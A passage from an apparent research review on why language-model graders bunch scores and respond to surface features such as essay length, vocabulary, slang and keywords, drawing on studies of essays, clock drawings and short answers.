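If the argument is right, scores should also bunch most on the qualities a model judges worst. That fits the German stories, where o1's scores had the narrowest spread for the introduction and main part, the same criteria on which it ranked the stories poorly. On the bioscience essays, though, the spread of ChatGPT's marks was smaller than that of the human marks by about the same proportion on every criterion.

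### What would each cause predict?

Researchers have proposed several causes in the model, its instructions or the way it reports a score. These would produce different patterns, so it should be possible to tell them apart.

| Proposed cause | Where scores should bunch | What should reduce the bunching |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes a cautious guess | Around the human average | Work that is easier to judge |
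| The model doesn't know the class or local standard | Low, middle or high, depending on the standard it assumes | Information about the students or local marking |
| Only vague words separate the rubric's levels | On the level whose wording fits most competent work | Concrete descriptions of each level |
| The model lacks examples of very good and very bad work | Around the middle | Scored examples from both ends |
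| The model reports only its likeliest score | On a few favourite numbers | Using the probabilities of all the scores |
| Training has made the model agreeable | Near the top | Using the model as it was before that training |
| Training has taught the model to avoid extremes | Around the middle | Using the model as it was before that training |

Models may also bunch scores because they read only the surface of the work and miss the differences that matter to people. If so, their scores would correlate weakly with human scores. The evidence for this needs a separate discussion.

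### Missing knowledge of the students

A teacher marks a story by a ten-year-old against other stories by ten-year-olds. A model given only the story may compare it with adult writing, and by that standard a whole class can look almost equally weak.

Kim's *The Art of Crafting Prompts for Essay Grading with ChatGPT* provides a partial test. An older version of ChatGPT scored 2,687 essays that pupils in Grades 4 to 8 wrote about iPads in school, with a top score of 7. Some prompts specified that ChatGPT was grading for students at a particular level. The correlations in the table are the square roots of the published $R^2$ values.

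| Prompt | Average score | Standard deviation | Spread ratio | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4.03 | 1.13 | 1.00 | |
| No level named | 2.02 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Elementary school | 3.23 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| College | 2.41 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Graduate school | 2.34 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Telling ChatGPT the right age group raised its average score by more than a point and nearly doubled the spread of its scores, but hardly changed the correlation. This is what we would expect if ChatGPT could already tell many of the essays apart but was using the wrong standard. Central tendency, the habit of scoring near the middle of the scale, doesn't explain the bunching, because the scores bunched near the bottom.

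Part of the wider spread may have come from scores moving away from the bottom of the scale, where they have little room to vary. The pupils' age also doesn't explain all of the change. Even the graduate-school prompt produced higher, more varied scores than the prompt that named no level, perhaps because it also told ChatGPT to act as an essay grader.

On the physics essays, by contrast, models that marked without guidance spread their marks more widely than human markers did, with a standard deviation of 11.0 compared with 6.1. Their average mark was also lower, at 52.4 compared with 66.3. Adding the official marking guidance made little difference. When the models also received five sets of marked essays, ranging from weak to strong, their average rose to 64.0 and the standard deviation fell to 4.3, but their agreement with the human markers about which essays were better stayed close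 to zero.

The marks were widely spread at the start partly because the figures pool five models, some much harsher than others, so they don't prove that each model spread its own marks widely. The marked essays brought the models' marks closer to each other as well as to the humans' marks. But the result still doesn't fit well with the idea that models bunch their marks because they don't know the local standard, since the spread narrowed when the models learned it.

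The level of the scores can also change separately from how well they rank the work. In the same study, models marked AI-written answers to structured physics questions, either without a reference solution or with a deliberately wrong one. With the wrong solution, the average error of the models' combined marks rose from 12.7% to 31.6% of the available marks, while their rank correlation with human marks fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. The models adopted much of the wrong solution's standard but could still usually tell better answers from worse ones.

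### Vague words in the rubric

Kay and colleagues suspect that the rubric makes scores bunch together. Neighbouring levels may differ only by a word such as "good", "excellent" or "outstanding". Experienced markers learn what these words mean in their department, but a model has to infer their meaning. Kay and colleagues used the same rubric throughout, so they could not test whether clearer levels would produce more varied marks.

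Some evidence suggests that a rubric's wording can affect bunching. On the ten lighting projects, GPT-4's marks became as widely spread as the instructors' once it had their rubric. The definition of a 5 in Llama's instructions may explain some of the top scores it gave the forum stories.

Naming criteria without describing the levels appears to change the scores very little. Kim tried three lists of criteria, including one with structure and argument and another with grammar and relevance. ChatGPT's averages stayed between 1.90 and 2.03, and its standard deviations between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the results with no criteria.

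Kim also compared words with numbers more directly. The standard deviation was 0.64 when ChatGPT chose from seven labels between "Very Poor" and "Excellent", and 0.94 when it gave a single number. This is weak evidence against using words, because changing the format of the reply narrowed the scores almost as much. When ChatGPT had to give its number in a data format called JSON, the standard deviation was 0.68.

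Describing each score level concretely doesn't prevent bunching either. In the Clock Drawing Test, clinicians look for signs of cognitive decline in a patient's drawing of a clock showing ten past eleven. Scores run from 0, for a drawing not recognisable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested models from three companies on 597 of these drawings, and all of the models tended to move scores from the ends of the scale toward the middle.

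Scorza, Cassano and Di Blas, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Replicate Human Grading?*, blame rubrics for a different reason. They found that GPT-4o and a smaller version of it were better at grading average answers than very weak or very strong ones. They think the models followed the rubric so strictly that they missed partial understanding in weak answers and creative reasoning in excellent ones.

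This could explain why the best work gets too little credit, but not why weak work gets too much, because a grader that misses partial understanding should score weak answers too low. Scorza and colleagues also report the lower accuracy at the extremes for a set of questions that had no formal rubric, where the models inferred the standard from scored examples, so strict use of a rubric can't explain that result.

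### Missing examples of the best and worst work

Rangel and Davalos point out that bunching is strongest at the ends of the scale, where essays are rare and the rubric provides the least guidance. Only 7% of their essays had a human score of 5 or 6. But the models read each essay separately, so they had no information about how rare high scores were in this collection. The rubric also described each of the six levels, so if the models lack something, it is more likely a sense of what a 6 looks like in practice.

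Zhang and colleagues tested this with the clock drawings. They used about 100 drawings at each score, so the best and worst drawings were as common as the average ones. GPT-5 first scored the drawings from the written scale alone. It then scored them again after seeing 30 examples, five for each score.

| Instructions | Average error | Correct among drawings scored 0 | Correct among drawings scored 5 |
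|---|---|---|---|
| Written scale only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Written scale and 30 examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Written scale without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a great deal with the best drawings but only a little with the worst. A lack of examples may therefore explain part of the bunching, but even with examples, GPT-5 gave most of the worst drawings a higher score and nearly half of the best a lower one.

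The third row covers another possible explanation, that medical language makes a model cautious about extreme judgements. When Zhang and colleagues removed the medical terms, the results got worse. The model seems to have benefited from knowing what the drawings were for, which fits the evidence that graders do badly without context.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that GPT-5 avoided the ends of the scale, rather than being unable to distinguish the drawings. Their figures support this at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 correctly scored 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0, and it gave a 0 to only about 2% of those that deserved a 1, so it could detect a difference but used the lowest score only for the clearest cases.

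Reluctance explains the scores at the top of the scale less well. GPT-5 gave the top score to 26 of the drawings that humans scored 4, but to only 22 of those they scored 5. A reluctant grader would give few 5s, but it should still give more of them to the better drawings. GPT-5 may have been unable to tell the top two levels apart, or the human scores may not have separated them reliably.

Much of the problem may be unavoidable, because an ordinary image classifier trained on a large collection of human-scored clock drawings has it too. GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower than the classifier's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096). GPT-5 made errors toward the middle on 34.0% of the drawings, and the classifier did so on 25.6%. Any imperfect grader would probably make most of these errors, so only the difference of about eight percentage points needs an explanation specific to language models.

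### What a single number leaves out

When a language model reaches the point where the score should appear, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, including the tokens for the scores. The software then picks one. At the lowest setting of "temperature", which controls randomness, it always picks the most likely one.

Here are the probabilities a model might give for three stories on a scale from 1 to 5.

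| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0% | 5% | 45% | 40% | 10% | 3 | 3.55 |
| Story B | 10% | 40% | 45% | 5% | 0% | 3 | 2.45 |
| Story C | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 5 | 4.50 |

A student would see a 3 for both A and B, although the model considers A clearly better. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistent judgements. The alternative is to use all the probabilities. If $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$, the average is

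$$\bar s = \sum_s s\,p(s).$$

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on pairs of chatbot answers for which the better answer was already known. The average did better than the likeliest score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On one of the two collections, GPT-4o scored each answer separately on a nine-point scale without writing an explanation. It picked the better answer 88.0% of the time with the average and 84.0% with the likeliest score.

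Ties explain most of the difference. On that collection, GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied for 17% of the pairs. The averages still differed in these pairs, and the answer with the higher average was the right one 72% of the time. With 99 possible scores instead of nine, the most likely scores were still tied for 20% of the pairs, as one would expect if the model kept using the same few numbers.

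Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that using the probabilities usually worked better than taking a single score. The best range of scores varied with the model and the material.

Asking for an explanation before the score may make ties more common. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's probability distribution over scores narrowed after it wrote a short explanation, with the standard deviation falling from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Once the model has written that a story is "competent but predictable", the score is largely settled. The researchers tried only one explanation prompt for each type of task, so other prompts may have less effect.

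None of this shows that single scores cause central tendency. In the table above, averaging separates A from B, but it also lowers C from 5 to 4.5, and the standard deviation of the three stories' scores falls from 0.94 to 0.84. Using the probabilities distinguishes pieces with the same score, which should improve the ranking, but it can also narrow the overall spread. Wang and colleagues measured correct choices between chatbot answers, not the spread of scores for student work.

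### Does training make models lenient?

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and usually also to produce replies that people prefer. These later stages are often called alignment. If people prefer agreeable replies, a model trained on their choices might grade student work too generously.

People seem to mildly prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines several collections in which people chose between two chatbot replies. In one of them, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of the pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and tied in the rest. Three models judged how agreeable the replies were, and all three found a difference in the same direction in every collection, though in one it was only 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

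This does not test grading, and agreeing with the person who asks a question differs from praising someone else's essay, especially when a teacher has asked for a strict mark.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that preference training might also teach models to avoid extreme scores, as human raters tend to do. That habit should push scores toward the middle, whereas agreeableness should push them toward the top.

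In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared small models before and after alignment, using four pairs from the Gemma, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. The models scored translations, grammar corrections and other material from 0 to 9.

Before alignment, the scores were fairly varied. Afterwards, they tended to bunch around 8, even when human scores followed quite different patterns. This is much closer to ceiling clustering than to central tendency, so agreeableness is a more likely explanation than a dislike of extremes. The scores bunched less for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, two languages that probably make up little of the alignment data.

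The effect was less consistent than this suggests. Sato and colleagues measured it with kurtosis, which is high when most scores are almost identical and a few are far away. Kurtosis rose after alignment in all 12 comparisons for grammar corrections but in only 15 of 28 for translations. Unlike the spread ratio, kurtosis doesn't show how much narrower the models' scores became than the human scores.

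Alignment also made the models better graders in most cases, raising their correlation with human scores in 32 of the 40 comparisons. Sato and colleagues note that the earlier models followed instructions poorly, so some of the spread in their scores may have been random.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a larger pair of models. The version without instruction training could not apply a rubric properly, so comparing it with the trained version did not separate the ability to judge from other effects of the training. Sato and colleagues also compared models only before and after the full alignment process, so instruction training alone might have caused the bunched scores. A better test would compare a model that already follows instructions with the same model after preference training, using student work that several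 people have scored.

Any general theory of leniency also has to explain harsh graders that were trained to be helpful assistants, such as the 11 models that scored American school essays in Sunkavalli's audit and the version of ChatGPT that Kim tested. If preference training does push scores upward, the task, the prompt or the choice of model can reverse the effect.

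## Which surface features earn credit?

In OPRAISE's 761 psychology essays, a wide vocabulary was more closely linked to high marks from the models than any other surface feature reported. OPRAISE grouped the features into categories and tested how well each category predicted the marks from Gemini, GPT and Claude, and the official human marks.

| Category | Examples of what the team measured |
|---|---|
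| Range of words | Five measures of how varied the vocabulary is |
| How ideas connect | Number of connectives (words such as "however"), overlap in content, people and things that recur |
| Sentence complexity | Length of sentences and words, number of clauses, use of the passive |
| Text length | Word count |

Every category had a small but statistically significant link with the models' marks, while the links with human marks were mostly negligible. Vocabulary had a small to medium link with the three models' combined marks, which came more from Gemini and Claude than from GPT. OPRAISE concludes that the models are oversensitive to language.

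The sample of 761 essays is large enough that a correlation of about 0.07 between a feature and the marks is statistically significant. But a feature with that correlation accounts for only half a percent of the variation in marks.

Random error in the human marks could also hide weak correlations. If vocabulary range had a true correlation of 0.20 with whatever each group of graders rewards, a human reliability of 0.67 would lower the observed human correlation to about 0.16, while the models' would stay near 0.20. Human reliability would have to be under 0.25 to bring that correlation below 0.10, so random error probably explains only a small part of the difference.

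### Why do short school essays gain marks?

On American school essays, the result for length is nearly the reverse. Rangel and Davalos found a rank correlation of 0.73 between an essay's length and its human score. For their 18 open-weight models, the median correlation was 0.42 and the highest was 0.51. All 18 graded more harshly, relative to the human raters, as the essays got longer.

| | Shortest fifth (up to 234 words) | Longest fifth (478 words or more) |
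|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 1.88 | 4.07 |
| Median model's difference from it | +0.52 | −0.78 |
| Median model's score, calculated from these | 2.40 | 3.29 |

On 36 of the 1,000 essays, at least two-thirds of the models missed the human score by two points or more, and these essays fit the same pattern. The 24 that the models scored too low had a median length of 674 words, and the 12 they scored too high had a median of 236. The median for the whole sample was 340 words.

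Part of this is score compression again. The human average rises by 2.19 points from the shortest fifth to the longest. If scores rise with length in a roughly straight line, the median model's correlation with length and its spread ratio of 0.62 predict a rise of

$$2.19\times\frac{0.42}{0.73}\times 0.62\approx 0.78.$$

The actual rise was about 0.89. The predicted rise would be 1.26 if the model's scores had a full spread and the same correlation with length. It would be 1.36 if the scores kept their narrow spread but correlated with length as strongly as the human raters' scores did. The weaker correlation and the bunched scores therefore matter about equally. With the raters' correlation, a model with scores this bunched would still over-score short essays.

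The size of the gap also depended on the essay question. For essays about car-free cities, length correlated at 0.60 with human scores and 0.52 with model scores, and agreement was the highest among the seven questions (median QWK 0.58). For essays about driverless cars, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.37, and agreement was the lowest (median QWK 0.38).

The raters may have rewarded longer work for its evidence rather than its word count, since a pupil who writes 500 words has room for more evidence than one who stops at 200. Still, once length has been fitted to some of the human scores, it predicts them better than any of the open-weight models do. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models that give length less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes.

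Human raters show the same preference in other collections. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) compared ChatGPT and Llama with human raters on an older set of American school essays and found a link between length and human scores. Kundu and Barbosa also worked on a larger follow-up, *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,783 essays and 1,569 narratives by American pupils, and 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English. In these collections, work that humans scored higher was substantially longer, but its readability hardly differed.

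Mathew and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and from Llama 2 to Llama 4. They then read the essays where model and human scores differed most. Many essays with very low human scores were readable but short, with little support for their claims. The models often scored these essays a little higher, with comments that they had at least addressed the question.

### Can both results be right?

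OPRAISE found models that responded to length more than people did, and Rangel and Davalos found models that responded to it less. These results are compatible because each team compared its models with a different group of people. For example, a model that adds half a point for every 200 words would give length less credit than school raters who add a full point, but more than university markers who add nothing.

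The choice of model can't explain why the two groups of people differed, since no model was involved in the human marks. Age can't fully explain it either, because human scores also rose with length among the undergraduates learning English, although for language learners a longer essay may be a sign of fluency. The essay topic matters to some extent, since the correlation between human scores and length ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 across topics within Rangel and Davalos's one collection.

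A more likely reason is how much the essays varied in length. Some of the school essays were several times as long as others, and a very short one may be unfinished. University assignments usually have a word limit, so most students write about the same amount, and length can't predict much about their marks. OPRAISE's essays also came from 87 different assignments, so some of the variation in length probably came from the instructions rather than the students. This would help explain why the link between length and the models' scores was also weaker at university.

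Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A test would require running the same models on both kinds of essay and checking whether the link between human scores and length weakens when the school sample includes only essays of similar length.

### What does a correlation leave open?

Long essays, varied vocabulary and good ideas tend to come from the same students. Any of three explanations could produce the same correlation between a wide vocabulary and high marks from a model: the model rewards unusual words, a richer argument needs more words to express it, or students who read a lot write better in every way.

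Researchers can adjust for one feature at a time. With $h$ for human scores, $m$ for model scores and $\ell$ for length, the correlation between human and model scores after removing length is

$$r_{hm\cdot\ell}=\frac{r_{hm}-r_{h\ell}\,r_{m\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{h\ell}^2)(1-r_{m\ell}^2)}}.$$

Adjusting for length lowers the median model's correlation with human raters on the school essays from 0.53 to 0.36, so length explains only part of their agreement. But the adjustment also removes any real quality that comes with length, such as fuller evidence, and it doesn't control for the other things good writers do.

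Vocabulary range is hard to measure separately from length. The simplest measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words, and it falls as an essay grows because writers reuse common words. If an essay has 400 different words in its first 1,000 and 600 in its full 2,000, the ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.30. Guiraud's index, another of OPRAISE's five measures, divides by the square root of the total instead, and for the same essay it rises from 12.6 to 13.4.

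An experiment can do better by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) shows why this matters, although it used technical texts rather than student work. Two versions of the Gemma model scored the same texts differently, and length and style were the strongest predictors of which texts had unusual gaps between the two scores. The researchers shortened the 24 most extreme texts to about 69% of their length while keeping the claims and numbers. In a separate test, they removed hedging and emphasis but kept the length about the same.

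Neither change had much effect on the gap. Shortening the texts changed it by 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.15 to 0.21), and the plainer style changed it by 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.15). Length had predicted the gap without causing it. Length may still have affected the scores themselves, if both versions rewarded it equally.

An experiment like this depends on rewriting that keeps the content. If the casual version of an essay also loses a step in the argument, it may deserve a lower score. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of model-written peer review, rewrote scientific papers to sound more or less confident, among other changes, and used software to check how closely the new versions matched the originals in meaning. The similarity scores ranged from 0.895 to 0.982, out of a maximum of 1.

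### What happens when only the wording changes?

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) altered several surface features, one at a time, in 545 short answers. The answers averaged 54 words and came from a test of skills such as teamwork and problem-solving. Each question describes a situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and asks the student how to handle it.

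The scorer used GPT-5-series models to look for relevant features in each answer and a statistical formula to turn those features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan, who both work for the company that runs the test, fitted the formula to human ratings and designed the system to ignore writing quality.

The table compares the altered answers with the originals, which averaged 3.11. Cohen's $d$ is the average change divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

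| Change to the answers | Average score | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added retelling of the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Simplified to a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at a first-year university reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
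| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |

Padding the answers didn't help. Retelling the situation made them 77% longer but barely changed the average score, and repeating the whole answer lowered it. Walsh and Ivan note that the same repetition had raised scores from an earlier kind of automated scorer by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

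The stock sentence raised the average score a little, and weak answers probably got most of the credit. The standard deviation fell from 1.17 to 1.02, as it would if low scores rose more than high ones. Answers already near the top had little room to gain. A memorised phrase could therefore contribute to both complaints about model grading, bunched scores and credit for surface features, though the effect here was small.

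The reading-level test changed vocabulary and sentence structure together. The average score rose by only 0.33 points from the simplest version to the most complex, and the effect of style may be even smaller, because the simplest answers averaged 42 words and may have lost some content. If university essays worked the same way, most of the link between vocabulary and marks in OPRAISE would come from other traits of students who use varied words, not from the words themselves. But OPRAISE's models marked whole essays without a formula fitted to human ratings, so they may respond to style more than the scorer in the reading-level test did.

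Connectives are harder to assess because these experiments didn't change them on their own. Some older scoring programs gave extra credit for phrases such as "on the other hand", according to Walsh and Ivan. Language models and people seem to judge connectives differently. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, which used academic writing by graduate students in their second language, the models' scores for connectives were consistently more than a point away from the human scores. This gap could mean that the models gave connectives too much credit or too little.

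### Do spelling, grammar and slang cost marks?

Language models can also penalize surface errors too heavily, though most complaints about surface features concern undeserved credit. In Kucia and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 scored grammar and conventions about a full point too low. Mathew and colleagues suspect that such harshness is one reason the best essays lose marks. They ran a grammar checker on the essays with the highest possible human score and found at least one error in every essay, most often in spelling. The models often pointed out such errors in their feedback, and they scored these essays lower than the human graders did.

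The lower scores aren't strong evidence that the errors mattered, because bunched scores or imperfect ranking would have the same effect. Every top essay had an error, so there were no error-free ones for comparison. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that existing collections can't test their idea that people are more tolerant of small errors.

They also trained a second model to predict each score from the praise and criticism in the feedback, to see which comments went with high and low scores. On the pupils' narratives, criticism of conventions was the best predictor of GPT-3.5's scores, while praise for ideas was by far the best predictor of GPT-4.1's. For GPT-5 mini, criticism of style and praise for ideas were about equally important, and criticism of conventions mattered much less. If the comments reflect how the models reached their scores, the newer GPT models may have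 given less weight to conventions when scoring narratives.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the kind of experiment that Mathew and colleagues lacked. They wrote 20 correct answers for each of three question types (mathematics, programming and essay) and made three altered versions of every answer. One had grammar and spelling errors, one used slang and casual phrasing, and one imitated a non-native speaker. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored the originals and the altered versions from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

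| Change to the essays | Average change, Llama 3.3 | Average change, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

All six reductions were statistically significant, but only one of the 12 comparisons for mathematics and programming was. When a problem has a definite solution, the model can apparently recognise it when it is written in slang, but an essay's tone affects its score even when the instructions forbid this.

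Jadhav and colleagues' effect sizes aren't comparable with Walsh and Ivan's, because their figures match the average loss divided by the spread of the losses rather than the spread of the scores. Llama took about two points off nearly every informal essay, so the losses hardly varied and Cohen's $d$ reached 4.25. As a share of the scale, the loss was about 21% for informal language and 7% for grammar and spelling errors, compared with about 3% for random errors in 30% of the characters in Walsh and Ivan's test.

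Several differences could explain why one scorer penalised errors and the other did not. The GPT-5-series models are newer, and they only had to find relevant behaviour in a short answer, while Llama and Qwen had to give an essay an overall score. Walsh and Ivan's formula also came from ratings by people trained to score this test.

No human rater scored Jadhav and colleagues' altered essays, so it is also unclear how far Llama and Qwen went wrong by human standards. A teacher might have found the slang versions less convincing too. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which trained human raters gave very different scores to texts with and without spelling errors.

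### Do models give credit for keywords?

A science answer can contain all the right terms and still get the explanation wrong. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model would miss such errors. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model now several generations old, and 12 science questions for American middle-school students. One question asked students to show what happens to water and dye particles when the water is heated or cooled.

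The researchers first asked Mixtral to write scoring rules and compared them with rules by human experts. When Mixtral saw the expert rules for the other 11 questions as examples, its rules matched the human ones fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.66. (F1 combines the share of the model's rules that match a human rule and the share of human rules that the model covers, and 1 is perfect.) When Mixtral also saw up to five human-graded answers, F1 fell to 0.35.

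The new rules often named topics without requiring an explanation. One was "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating", where "model" means the student's explanation. A student could satisfy that rule without knowing that heated molecules move faster. Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, calls this "over-inferring" in the University of Georgia's account of the study. In his example, a student mentions a rise in temperature, and the language model infers that the student also understands how the particles move.

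Mixtral then scored 100 answers to each question. It was right 35% of the time without detailed rules and 50% with the human-written ones. Even the higher figure is poor, because the answers were evenly divided among two or three levels, so guessing would have got between a third and a half of them right.

Mixtral graded almost as accurately with rules that focused on keywords (48.4%) as with the better rules (49.4%). Students who use the right terms usually understand them, so a grader can rely on keywords and still appear to grade well. Wu and colleagues inferred this shortcut from the rules Mixtral wrote, rather than testing for it more directly with answers that used the right terms but had faulty reasoning.

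The more recent *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025) counted an answer as fully correct only if the student also gave correct evidence and reasoning. On 231 randomly chosen answers, the model agreed well with human graders, with an average kappa of 0.77 over three questions. It was slightly less likely than they were to call an answer completely correct, whereas over-inferring would make it more likely to. It also identified cases in which students had reached the right answer through a wrong explanation.

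Good results on one set of questions may not carry over to another. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored short answers. How hard the answers were for human experts to score had no detectable effect on how well the models did, and some of the easiest tasks for people were among the hardest for models. The scoring scheme in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) could help explain why. It rates 996 science answers separately on coverage of the expected concepts and completeness of the reasoning, so an answer that only lists correct terms need not earn credit for an explanation.

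Graders are sometimes right to give credit for visible elements. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, models agreed best with human markers on tasks where a good answer has features that anyone can check. A scientific graph, for example, needs sensible axes, labels and units, so a grader should look for them. But a story can contain a lot of detail without being creative.

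A more demanding test is to change the content and see whether the score changes too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model wrote two replies to each of 493 conversations, one that met a given rule and one that broke it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, then judged each reply separately. It passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of the pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8%. In the remaining 44%, it gave both replies the same verdict. Tossing a coin for each reply would produce 25%, 25% and 50% on average.

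Walsh and Ivan's scorer did much better. They paired each student's answer with a question it hadn't been written for, so the prose was unchanged but the answer was irrelevant. When the new question tested a different skill, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69. When it tested the same skill, the average fell only to 2.38, and just 13% of the answers got the lowest score. Some of that remaining credit may be fair, since advice about working together can apply to more than one group project. But a student could also earn marks by describing the right kind of behaviour without addressing the situation in the question.

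## Does shallow reading explain the scores?

Khan and colleagues suggest that their grader gave flat scores because it read the journey maps shallowly. They think the empathy scores showed "surface-level sensitivity to emotional or structural cues", so a map with feelings written on it may have earned credit whether or not the student understood the user. They also suspect that the grader over-scored pain points because it missed deficiencies. They did not test these interpretations, for example by editing maps to see whether the scores changed.

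Lundgren (2024), in *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, had drawn a similar conclusion about GPT-4 from 60 master's essays in political science. Lundgren tried four prompts, ranging from a bare request for a grade to full criteria with two reference papers and the expected spread of grades. GPT-4's correlation with the teachers' grades stayed between 0.26 and 0.43, so Lundgren inferred that it was mostly scoring general qualities such as language. If so, GPT-4 could overlook a hypothetical essay that used its evidence creatively but was poorly written. However, Lundgren didn't measure the language of the real essays.

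The wording of the Singapore rubric makes shallow reading plausible. A journey map is supposed to show the user's emotions and pain points, so nearly every student who follows the instructions will include some. Pain points earn a 4 if they are "identified clearly but may lack depth". A grader could therefore justify a 4 by finding clearly labelled pain points, without checking whether they matter to the user.

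### How would a checklist produce these scores?

In an invented example, ten students each map a passenger's bus journey, and an instructor scores the maps for empathy. One grader works from a checklist, giving a 4 if the map mentions emotions, motivations and needs, and a 3 if one of them is missing. Another understands the maps as well as the instructor does, but is wrong about how good a map must be to earn each score.

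| Invented map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Checklist grader | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader with a misplaced scale | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Map 2 has a worried face at the bus stop and an angry face on the bus. It shows that the passenger wants to get to work and needs comfort, but not what made the passenger angry. The instructor gives it a 2. The checklist grader finds all three elements and gives it a 4.

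Both graders score the weak maps too high and the best maps too low. The spread ratio is 0.29 for the checklist grader and 0.50 for the grader with the misplaced scale. They differ mainly in how they rank the maps. The misplaced-scale grader's scores have a correlation of 1 with the instructor's, and doubling them and subtracting 4 restores the instructor's scores exactly. The checklist grader's correlation is 0.49, almost entirely because of map 1. No formula applied to its scores can separate the nine maps it scored 4, although the instructor's scores for them range from 2 to 5.

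### Could the model read well but misjudge the scale?

Rangel and Davalos believe real models are more like the second grader. They argue that the models failed to anchor their scores to the human scale, and that reading comprehension was not the problem. Their main reason is that a small set of human-scored essays was enough to close most of the gap between model and human scores.

The two views predict different results.

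| | If the model reads shallowly | If the model misplaces the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Poor among pieces that all contain the expected elements | Close to the human ranking |
| Calibration on human-scored work | Helps little | Removes most of the error |
| Choosing the better of two pieces | Often wrong when both contain the elements | Usually right, even if the two pieces had the same score |
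| Differences between criteria | Worst on criteria that need interpretation | No particular link with interpretation |

Noise in the human scores can also look like shallow reading, because people tend to disagree most about criteria that need interpretation.

### Does calibration settle the question?

Rangel and Davalos's conclusion goes further than their calibration results support. Adjusting the combined scores of the three best models raised QWK only to 0.621, and adding essay length raised it to 0.758. Much of the gain therefore came from imitating how human raters responded to length. This doesn't show that the models understood the essays, but it doesn't show that they read shallowly either, since they gave less weight than people did to length, the easiest surface feature to see.

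Other results are also mixed. When Kim told an older version of ChatGPT the pupils' age group, its scores spread out much more but their correlation with human scores hardly changed, as one would expect from a misplaced scale. But when Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT human marks for bioscience essays, in one condition along with the markers' feedback, they found only modest and inconsistent improvements. ChatGPT's marks also rose so little with the human marks that a misplaced scale can't easily be the whole explanation, although each essay had only one human marker.

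### Can models choose the better of two pieces?

A grader whose only fault is misplacing the levels on a scale should do well when asked which of two pieces is better, because that question doesn't use a scale. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports some support for this. Attorneys ranked answers written at three levels of quality, and comparing the answers in pairs recovered that order better than rubric scores did.

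The results are less encouraging for creative writing. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a model's choices with a human reviewer's on 30 pairs of model-written pieces, with ties allowed. The model and the reviewer agreed on which piece followed its instructions better in 19 pairs (QWK 0.544), but on which was better creative writing in only 12 (QWK 0.078).

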